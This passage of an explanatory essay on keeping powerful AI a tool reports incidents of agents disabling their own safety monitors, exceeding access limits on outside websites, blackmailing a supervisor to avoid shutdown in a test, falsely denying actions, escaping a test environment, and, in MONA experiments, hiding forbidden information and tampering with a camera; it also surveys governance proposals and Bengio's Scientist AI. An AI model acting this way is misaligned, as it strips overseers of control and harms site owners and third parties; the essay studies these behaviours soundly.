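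Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, and hadn't determined whether the cause was excessive zeal or a tendency to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't consider these incidents its most severe, but they are important because the agents were doing ordinary jobs.

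Anthropic's cases involved other people's websites, some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form it should have left alone, reaching data that required payment or special access, and getting round limits on its own web-reading tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less serious than earlier incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

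### Persistence, imitation or goals of their own

Over-persistence is the simplest explanation for most of these incidents. An agent that has learned to get past error messages may treat a restriction as another error message. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the earlier break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also found that in those incidents the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, never hid what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. An agent using the exercises as cover for another aim would probably have behaved differently.

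A small calculation shows how training could produce this. Suppose 5 per cent of training tasks run into a restriction. An agent that stops at the restriction always scores 0 on those tasks, while one that works around it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Working around it raises the average score across all tasks by 0.03, a small gain but enough for training to favour. If monitors catch one workaround in five, the penalty for getting caught has to be more than three times the reward for success for stopping to score higher on average. With a smaller penalty, the agent keeps working around restrictions, and training may then favour workarounds that the monitors miss.

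This persistence can be dangerous even if it is "benign" in the sense that the user supplied the aim. Omohundro's chess robot had only the aim its makers gave it, and it still had a reason to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish a coding job is already a problem for the safety claim, whether or not it wants anything after the job is done.

Imitation is a better explanation for some of the staged experiments. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says it has completely removed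 the behaviour from newer models. The scenario resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers could continue the story without any wish to survive.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay by Archer and Nobel Suhendra in the magazine Noema, goes further and argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. They say a machine intelligent enough to outwit everyone would also notice when carrying out a command literally had become absurd, and would question it, as a sensible person does. Chess engines never question their commands, but nobody fears them, because the rules of chess fix their goal and every situation they can meet. Archer and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has begun and can't step outside it. On this view, the blackmail and the attack on Hugging Face show the limits of the models'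 general intelligence.

The description fits the blackmail test well, but it fits other evidence less well. OpenAI's two agents considered whether the safeguards should stay and weakened them anyway. Anthropic edited the record of one break-in to make it clearer that the target was real, and found that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Recognising that a command has become harmful and giving that fact enough weight are separate abilities, and the essay's argument works only if a machine with the first always has the second. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a model which merely writes "this may be real" hasn't understood it. Even then, people would need protection from the plots it extends. They accept in their essay that AI still poses risks.

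The evidence that models have goals of their own is mainly behaviour that doesn't help with the assigned task. Protecting a badly performing peer is the best example, and the GPT-6 Astra agent's false denial may be another. But changes in wording greatly reduced several of these behaviours, which would be unexpected if the models held their goals firmly. A cautious model with a hidden goal might also obey clear instructions while waiting for a better chance, so compliance in a test can't rule out a hidden goal.

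These explanations can also combine. Pretraining teaches a model many ways to behave, including those of fictional machines that resist being shut down, and rewards then strengthen the ones that finish tasks. Developers need to know which explanations apply because the remedies differ. Changing the training text would help with imitation, and changing the rewards would help with persistence, but neither would necessarily remove an established aim that already produced good behaviour in training.

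### Measuring a goal from outside and inside

One way to test for a goal is to see how well it predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze. Suppose that at each junction one of two passages leads to the cheese. If the mouse takes that passage half the time, the supposed goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss, and the measure is zero. If the mouse takes it 90 per cent of the time, the goal improves the prediction by 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per junction. If the mouse always takes it, the measure reaches its maximum of one bit per junction.

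A model that is pursuing a goal may still score low on a test of goal-directedness if it has mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of direction by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floor to dense mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how a particular layout looked.

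Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. If they are right, an association in the training data can produce what looks like an extra goal, and imitation and pursuit of a task can both affect the same series of moves.

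The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. It correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares, and it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. When it made those moves, the model seems to have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

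The researchers also decoded the model's plans from its internal activity just before it acted. They predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, but five moves in a row only 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent by chance. Simple changes to the internal activity didn't reliably change what the model did, so the decoded information accompanies the model's choices but wasn't shown to cause them. The researchers also knew the goal from the start, whereas a developer looking for a hidden aim doesn't know what to decode.

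In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, no path is better than another for finding it, so a mouse that is searching hard looks the same as one that is wandering. If a maze does have cheese and the mouse reaches it, the mouse may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or something yellow. Each of these goals predicts the same moves in this maze but different ones elsewhere, and an observer can always describe the goal in more detail. With two mice that react to each other, measuring goal-directedness soon takes too much calculation to carry out.

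Goals are also hard to find by looking inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, so the failure shows that one classifier can't easily work out what many networks have learned. Researchers may still be able to do this for a single network they have studied closely, as they partly did in the work on grids.

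Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model of goals fits a system. They prefer realistic simulations in which researchers watch for persistence or for interference with others, without having to decide what the system wants. They also accept that existing measures can be useful in practice. An engineer can test a prediction that an agent will respect the next restriction, even if philosophers never agree on what a goal is. But the possibility claim for tool AI would require a trained network to have no goals at all, and no test of this kind can certify that.

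### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers can also change what they reward. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a form of reinforcement learning in which later results don't affect the reward for an earlier step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means the agent learns to do well only on its present step, and the approval comes from a judge who looks ahead to estimate whether that step is good.

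Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at time *t* that increases the sum of all rewards from then on, *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + … MONA trains it to increase only *r*ₜ + *A*ₜ, where *A*ₜ is a judge's approval of that action. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The program passes thorough tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial ones every time. If the agent is rewarded when the program passes, ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, a judge reads the tests before anyone knows the result and gives thorough tests an approval score of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2. Training then favours thorough tests, because the agent gets no credit at the first step for making the second one easier.

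One of the paper's three experiments used almost this task. A language model wrote tests and then code, and its reward depended on whether the code passed its own tests. Ordinary training raised the measured reward but lowered the real quality of the code. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. In the second experiment, a language model prepared notes on a loan application and then used them to make a decision, and the reward favoured decisions biased by the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training led the model to pass on the forbidden information in a hidden form, and MONA didn't. In the third, an agent moved boxes in a small grid world while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to interfere with the camera to collect more reward, while the MONA agent did the job as intended.

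MONA removed the incentive to prepare for cheating, so the judge didn't have to detect it in any of these cases. A step that sets up a later trick gets no reward for doing so, unless the judge mistakes it for a good step. The method doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step, such as giving the judge a persuasive but false explanation. The old incentive would also return if the judge simply learned to approve whatever had led to high rewards in the past.

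The drawback is that the agent can't easily learn good plans whose value the judge fails to see. AlphaGo, for instance, found moves that strong human players would have advised against, and a judge who shared their views would have trained it to avoid them. A better judge reduces this problem, but if a judge could foresee everything the agent might discover, there would be little need for the agent. Judging every step also takes more work than judging only the final result. For eight attempts at a 100-step job, it means 800 approvals instead of eight checks. Developers can reduce the number by grouping several steps into one, but then training again rewards any trick that fits within the longer step.

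MONA still trains an agent that acts, and it still rewards immediate results, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI would remove rewards for results altogether. It is also unclear how much ability an agent trained this way would lose on a job of several hundred steps, because the experiments with language models had only two steps.

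## 2024 to 2026: proposals to keep powerful AI a tool by rule

A training method such as MONA restrains only developers who choose to use it. Some people want governments to forbid the most dangerous kind of AI and let companies build almost everything else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for this. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. He argues that people can have most of the benefits of AI without autonomous superintelligence, and that governments could stop companies from building it.

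### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but Aguirre also reads it as "autonomous general intelligence" and treats the three words as separate properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human involvement, generality is the range of tasks it can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. A system high in only one is fairly easy to manage, and one high in two is more useful but needs more care. The worst dangers come from systems high in all three. In March 2025, Aguirre considered that combination unique to humans.

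| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High | Light rules |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High enough to drive | Existing vehicle rules |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low | High | High | Permitted, with much more care |
| General agent | High | High | High | Strict liability and the tightest licensing, or a ban |

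Adding autonomy to a chatbot would be enough to make it the most dangerous kind of system. Aguirre wrote that general AI had so far remained a tool partly by design, but largely because it wasn't competent enough to carry out complex actions. By late 2026 leading models could finish much longer jobs, so a lack of competence no longer offered much protection.

Autonomy in this sense is different from having goals. It is a more practical basis for a law, because permissions are easier to inspect than goals. But a machine could pass the test and still steer the people who read its answers. The forecaster that starts a run on a bank to improve its score would count as passive, because it only publishes numbers.

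In "Engineering the future", the ninth chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre also asks for guarantees. He wants people to make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, its makers should state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify the figure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for scaffolds and eventually for AI itself.

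Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the same institute, uses the same three properties. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. In his version, each country sets safety standards for its own AI companies, as it does for drug makers. It does so out of self-interest, because a machine that nobody controls would endanger the country that built it.

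### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists, so it can give them better tools instead of building a machine to replace them. Many of the most capable scientific programs are narrow and use far less computing power than his limits would allow. He accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later, but argues that almost everyone could still benefit from a delayed superintelligence and that rushing might end in catastrophe.

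This argument is strongest if the delay is short and everyone waits. The longer the delay, the more people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. If only careful countries wait, they give up possible cures without gaining much safety.

In a 2025 scenario, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technology, described a 2035 in which people have developed advanced AI tools instead of AGI. The scenario makes the goal easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that rival countries would refrain from building AGI.

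In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a middle position he called "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that would far surpass people at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, while staying within set limits and always serving people. In Aguirre's terms, this allows very high intelligence but restricts generality and autonomy. But Suleyman was describing what Microsoft intended to build, so the company could change its plans if a rival's general agents sold better.

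Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that AI should stay a tool but see no need for drastic measures. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect large economic effects to take decades. Meanwhile, a growing share of people's jobs would consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, its main harms will be familiar ones such as inequality, and rules designed to prevent a machine takeover will make things much worse.

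The incidents of October 2026 give them some support, because OpenAI caught the agents that had weakened its monitoring. But OpenAI couldn't fully explain why the agents had done so, which makes it hard to be confident that people can keep control without a technical breakthrough.

### What the rules would measure

Aguirre's plan limits computing power because regulators can count arithmetic more easily than they can measure intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies would have to report models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The plan would cap the total computation behind any output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used by March 2025, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

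The speed limit would restrict some models more than others. By Aguirre's estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would let it run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP a second to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed, so the limit would hold it to about the pace of one person.

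A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the equipment for manufacturing them, so governments would have few firms to supervise. The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip could stop working after a licensed amount of computing until a regulator renewed its permission. Timing its reply to a signed message could show roughly where it was. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time.

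Aguirre expects the limits to become harder to maintain. He cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, five years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of nearly 100. To keep blocking the same systems, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵, the original reporting threshold. Cheaper hardware would also let more people reach the cap.

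Liability would depend on a system's properties instead of a computing total. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless, as the law often does for owners of wild animals. Aguirre would apply it to systems high in all three properties and spread it across the companies responsible for them, with personal criminal liability in some cases. A company could avoid strict liability by showing its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or had adequate guarantees. Courts could also order a company to stop dangerous work. But the threat of damages doesn't deter much if the harm would be greater than the company could pay for, and Aguirre agrees that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale disasters.

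He proposes licences for those, with requirements that rise with a system's general capability. For the weakest systems, companies would only have to notify the regulator, but for the strongest they would have to provide numerical guarantees of safety and control before starting development. Some uses would trigger closer scrutiny regardless of the three properties. An expert system for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, because a user could ask it how to make a virus more dangerous.

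### Turning a permitted system into a forbidden one

Limits on training can't prevent people from making a trained model more autonomous. A customer can put a permitted chatbot into the kind of loop that ran Auto-GPT and get an agent without any further training. Aguirre estimated a 90 per cent chance that combining models with known techniques would give machines human-level agency.

Users could also increase the other two properties. A laboratory might connect a protein predictor to a program that plans experiments and a robot that carries them out. All three are narrow, but together they could do much of a biologist's work. Aguirre recommends building large systems from limited parts, because people can monitor what passes between them. The code that connects the parts then mainly determines whether the result is a tool. Giving a model more computing time for each answer can also make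 it more capable, as it did for o3.

An inspector would therefore have to examine each product as people actually use it. Aguirre would apply strict liability to companies that create or host a model, but not to its end users. If a company could lose its exemption because of a customer's loop, it would have a reason to detect and block such loops. It can do this on its own servers, but not once customers have downloaded the model. Aguirre would give downloadable models no safety exemption and have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

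### If a rival builds agents anyway

A company or country that limits itself to tools may lose to one whose agents don't wait for human approval, as Gwern predicted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

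Aguirre replies that rules should bind everyone, and that no country wins a race to build a machine that can't be controlled. If one country could control such a machine, its rivals would have good reason to attack before the machine gave it a decisive advantage. On this view, the United States and China would both gain from an agreement not to build superintelligence, if each could check that the other was complying.

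Aguirre points out that armies haven't created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. The comparison is weak because such soldiers would take years to grow up and might offer little advantage, while AI agents already make money. He also admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they strongly want. His plan therefore depends on persuading governments that uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the country that built it.

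### An obedient tool and its owner

Tallinn and Karnofsky worried in 2011 that a tool would serve a bad owner as well as a good one. Aguirre illustrates the same danger with chemical weapons. A rich criminal can try to hire chemists, but will struggle to find a whole team willing to do something so plainly wrong. An expert machine that always obeys removes this obstacle.

Suppose a plot needs 20 specialists, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If machines replace 18 of the specialists, that chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. The same calculation applies to a president who needs officials to help rig an election. A tool with no goals has no reason of its own to refuse either request, so separate filters or restrictions on who can use it would have to block them.

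These restrictions create a conflict between preventing misuse and spreading power, which Aguirre calls an "acute tension". If a few companies keep the most powerful tools on their own servers, they can block criminals, but they or their governments also gain great power over everyone else. If they release the models freely, power spreads more widely, but users can strip out the safeguards. Aguirre suggests public and non-profit developers, a national fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and personal assistants with a legal duty to put the user's interests first. These measures could spread the profits without spreading the most dangerous abilities, though they would do little to stop a government that controlled both the models and the courts. Aguirre's first remedy is to stop companies from building superintelligence, because a weaker tool is usually less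 dangerous when misused.

### Control lost one approval at a time

People may also hand over control to AI that doesn't seek it. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI gives good advice "over and over again". Rivals use similar systems, so ignoring the advice would put the company at a disadvantage, and the executive's job slowly shrinks to clicking a button to approve what the AI recommends.

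Each approval can be reasonable. Suppose 98 of every 100 recommendations are right. An official who rejects ten, including both bad ones, also rejects eight good ones. Unless a bad recommendation does much more harm than a good one does good, the official does better by approving everything. But after a few years, there may be nobody in the office who remembers how to make the decision without the machine.

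Speed makes control harder. Aguirre compares an owner of superintelligence to the boss of a company where everyone else works 100 times as fast. If the boss spends a day on a decision, the staff have done 100 days' work by the time it arrives. He also compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, and cites Ashby's law, roughly that a controller needs as many ways to respond as the system has ways to vary. That is a good argument against directing every detail, but people often control things without doing so. Shareholders know little about a company's daily work, yet they can hire auditors and replace the management, which a fern can't do. The analogy therefore holds only if people would have no reliable way to check the machine's results or to stop it.

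A law could require a human signature on important decisions, but it can't easily make the signer exercise independent judgement. An agency could test for that by occasionally inserting bad recommendations among the AI's and counting how many its officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays. Such tests would show whether officials were still paying attention, but nobody could write a realistic test for mistakes that only a superintelligence would recognise.

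Some people who build AI already expect to lose control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who doesn't want people to live under a benevolent machine but sees no other option after superintelligence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree that the outcome is inevitable, but not that it is good.

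### Defending against hostile agents

Another objection is that someone will build hostile agents even if the law forbids it, and that only friendly agents will be fast enough to stop them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a milder version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. He has also said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

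Much defence can happen before an attack, when people have time to approve it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) described how advanced AI had found critical flaws in the software that runs the internet, as part of an urgent effort to make software safer. Aguirre wants a national programme to rewrite existing software with AI tools so that programmers can prove it secure. Both kinds of work suit a machine that finds problems and leaves people to decide what to do.

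An attack may leave no time for human approval, but a program that can only block suspicious traffic can do so within milliseconds. Such a program is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre's test permits it. The objection is strongest when the attacker is a general agent that changes its methods faster than defenders can write new rules. A country might need an equally flexible system to stop it, and would then have to trust the kind of system the plan forbids. That is a reason to prevent such attackers from existing, and also to worry about what happens if prevention fails.

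### Limits on autonomy in late 2026

Neither US policy nor the main company proposals of late 2026 require powerful AI to remain a tool. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some, but Aguirre complains that it doesn't prevent companies from developing superintelligence.

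Amodei's November essay proposes binding rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine these models, and the government could block both their release and their use inside the company.
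- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the speed limit directly restricts autonomy, and it applies only to developing better AI. A company that passed the other checks could still sell agents that run businesses without supervision. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

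Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because the public would be at risk if even one company ignored them. But legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and promised to make AI a priority, though one professor told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

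OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI didn't say where that threshold should be or who would enforce it.

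OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. But a model has the same perplexity whether it only answers questions or controls a company's bank account. The score could help regulators limit what a model is able to do, but they would need separate rules to keep it a tool.

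### Doing tasks and governing people

The companies also disagree in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases safely transfer authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Amodei saying "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. People who hold this view compare such cases to driving, arguing that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman also called for people to keep control of the future.

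Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that does more of their work. Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if that means some loss of efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Suleyman agreed with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds the denial unconvincing because of Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

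Driving is a good example for those who want to hand over tasks, because regulators can compare crashes over millions of similar journeys, which they can't do with economic policies. The difference between doing a task and governing also becomes less clear when one system does the same task everywhere. A machine that helps a doctor decide which patient needs a bed first is doing a task, but if every hospital in a country follows it, its ranking of patients becomes national health policy, even if no minister has approved it.

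## 2025 to 2026: Scientist AI, a predictor trained with no stake in outcomes

Even if a law forbids companies from building agents, someone still has to work out how to build a capable machine without goals to replace them. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, believes he knows how to train one. He calls it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who only tries to understand the data.

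Bengio and his colleagues first described the design in February 2025, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. People could use the system for research, as a check on AI agents, and to help build smarter AI more safely. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the system could make them about an imaginary world in which it didn't exist. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* took a different approach to the problem of forecasts influencing events. It also added a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the argument depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly.

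### One claim, from web page to answer

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as other language models, but a program would first rewrite each statement. The July paper uses an example from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The program records that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements go in as plain facts. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this step a "truthification pipeline", because it turns doubtful text into a list of true statements. It may also protect against hidden commands, because the system treats a web page's order to ignore earlier instructions only as evidence that somebody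 wrote those words.

A network then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given all these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it would start with giving every possible explanation of the world a starting probability, with more weight on shorter explanations. Each starting probability would then be multiplied by the probability of the data under that explanation, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The target for a statement *y* in a context *x* is written P₀(*y* | *x*, D), where P₀ stands for the starting probabilities and D for the data. No computer can do this calculation in full, so the network learns to approximate it.

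Some invented numbers show how this works. A web page might say the Earth is flat because it is flat, or because the Earth is round and a group of people share a false belief. Suppose these explanations start out equally likely, and the page would appear with a probability of 90 per cent if the Earth were flat and 1 per cent if it were round. The page alone then favours a flat Earth by 90 to 1. But if the data also include five independent measurements, each a thousand times as probable on a round Earth as on a flat one, the measurements together favour a round Earth by 10¹⁵ to 1. Combined with the page, they leave the chance of a flat Earth at about one in 11 trillion.

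Repeating the claim hardly changes this, because both explanations predict more pages once the first has shown that the group exists. If a model wrongly treated every page as independent evidence, eight pages would be enough to outweigh all five measurements.

In an April 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Rob Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that existing language models also rarely say that the Earth is flat. Bengio agreed, but said that they do reproduce biases that most people share. These biases would be harder for his own system to avoid than a belief in a flat Earth, because there may be few independent measurements to expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

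The network can answer a question directly or with the help of the Explainer, a second trained component that proposes statements that might be relevant. The network estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of them. Whenever a text makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the claim being true among the text's possible causes. If a text claims that the Earth is flat, the network therefore has to estimate the probability that it is, even if no record states the Earth's shape as a fact. This matters more in history or psychology, where nearly all the evidence is what people have said.

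A user can then ask about the world or about what people say. The network should give "the Earth is flat" a probability close to zero and "the society's website says that the Earth is flat" a probability close to one.

Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code uses the network to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the user receives the answer, and how likely it is if the system gives no answer. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk by more than a set amount. The answer about the Earth does not change the risk, so the code releases it.

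The code measures this rise in log-odds, where a probability *p* has log-odds of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the limit is 0.5. The code blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million, because the log-odds rise by about 1.1. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, which adds far more risk, because the log-odds rise by only 0.4. The rule would need a second limit for harms that are already likely.

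When an answer could change the outcome, as with the bank forecast, the network estimates what would happen after each answer the code might release. The code looks for an answer that would still be correct once released. If there are several, it chooses by rules that people have written and checked, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm.

### What the training may not use

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers expected developers to train an oracle by rewarding it for predictions that came true. Such a machine might lie to get more computing power so that it could predict better later. He compares his design to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people respond to it foolishly.

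The rule that is supposed to achieve this is consequence-invariant training. No part of the training may depend on what happens after people use the system's answers, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen. Developers therefore may not:

- reward the system because users liked its answers or because the answers led to good results
- penalise it because its answers led to harm
- train it to reduce the errors in forecasts it makes after release
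- add the observed effects of its answers to the data during the same training run
- choose between versions by how they did after release.

Developers may not penalise the network for harm, because training a system to prevent a result still teaches it to influence results. Bengio therefore leaves the prevention of harm to the separate code. The network may still learn to predict the effects of its answers. Developers may also record the actual effects and include them, as ordinary observations, in the data for a later version.

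A company can easily break the rule about choosing between versions by accident. If it keeps whichever version had the best record, it may be selecting for influence over outcomes, as with the firms that forecast bank failures, even if no version ever received a reward. Bengio would require the company to choose using only data it had before the release. But his rule can't bind customers, who may all move to the forecaster with the best record.

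The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after the system's release. Nothing in the data favours heads, so training should treat two predictors alike if their only difference is that "heads" and "tails" are swapped. Training that rewarded predictors for making the coin land heads would violate this definition. Bengio and his colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior itself satisfies it.

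They also give an example in which a forecast affects what it predicts. A marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast shifts the odds of each step. To bring the marker to +5 from anywhere, a predictor would have to push it right when it is below +5 and left when it is above. But left and right are equivalent in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor must behave on one side of zero as the mirror image of how it behaves on the other. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 rather than −5, though it could hold the marker near whichever of the two it happened to reach. It could also hold the marker at zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place. The definition doesn't cover results that the past already determines. The researchers regard it as a specification for designers and accept that it is difficult to test from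 a system's answers alone.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

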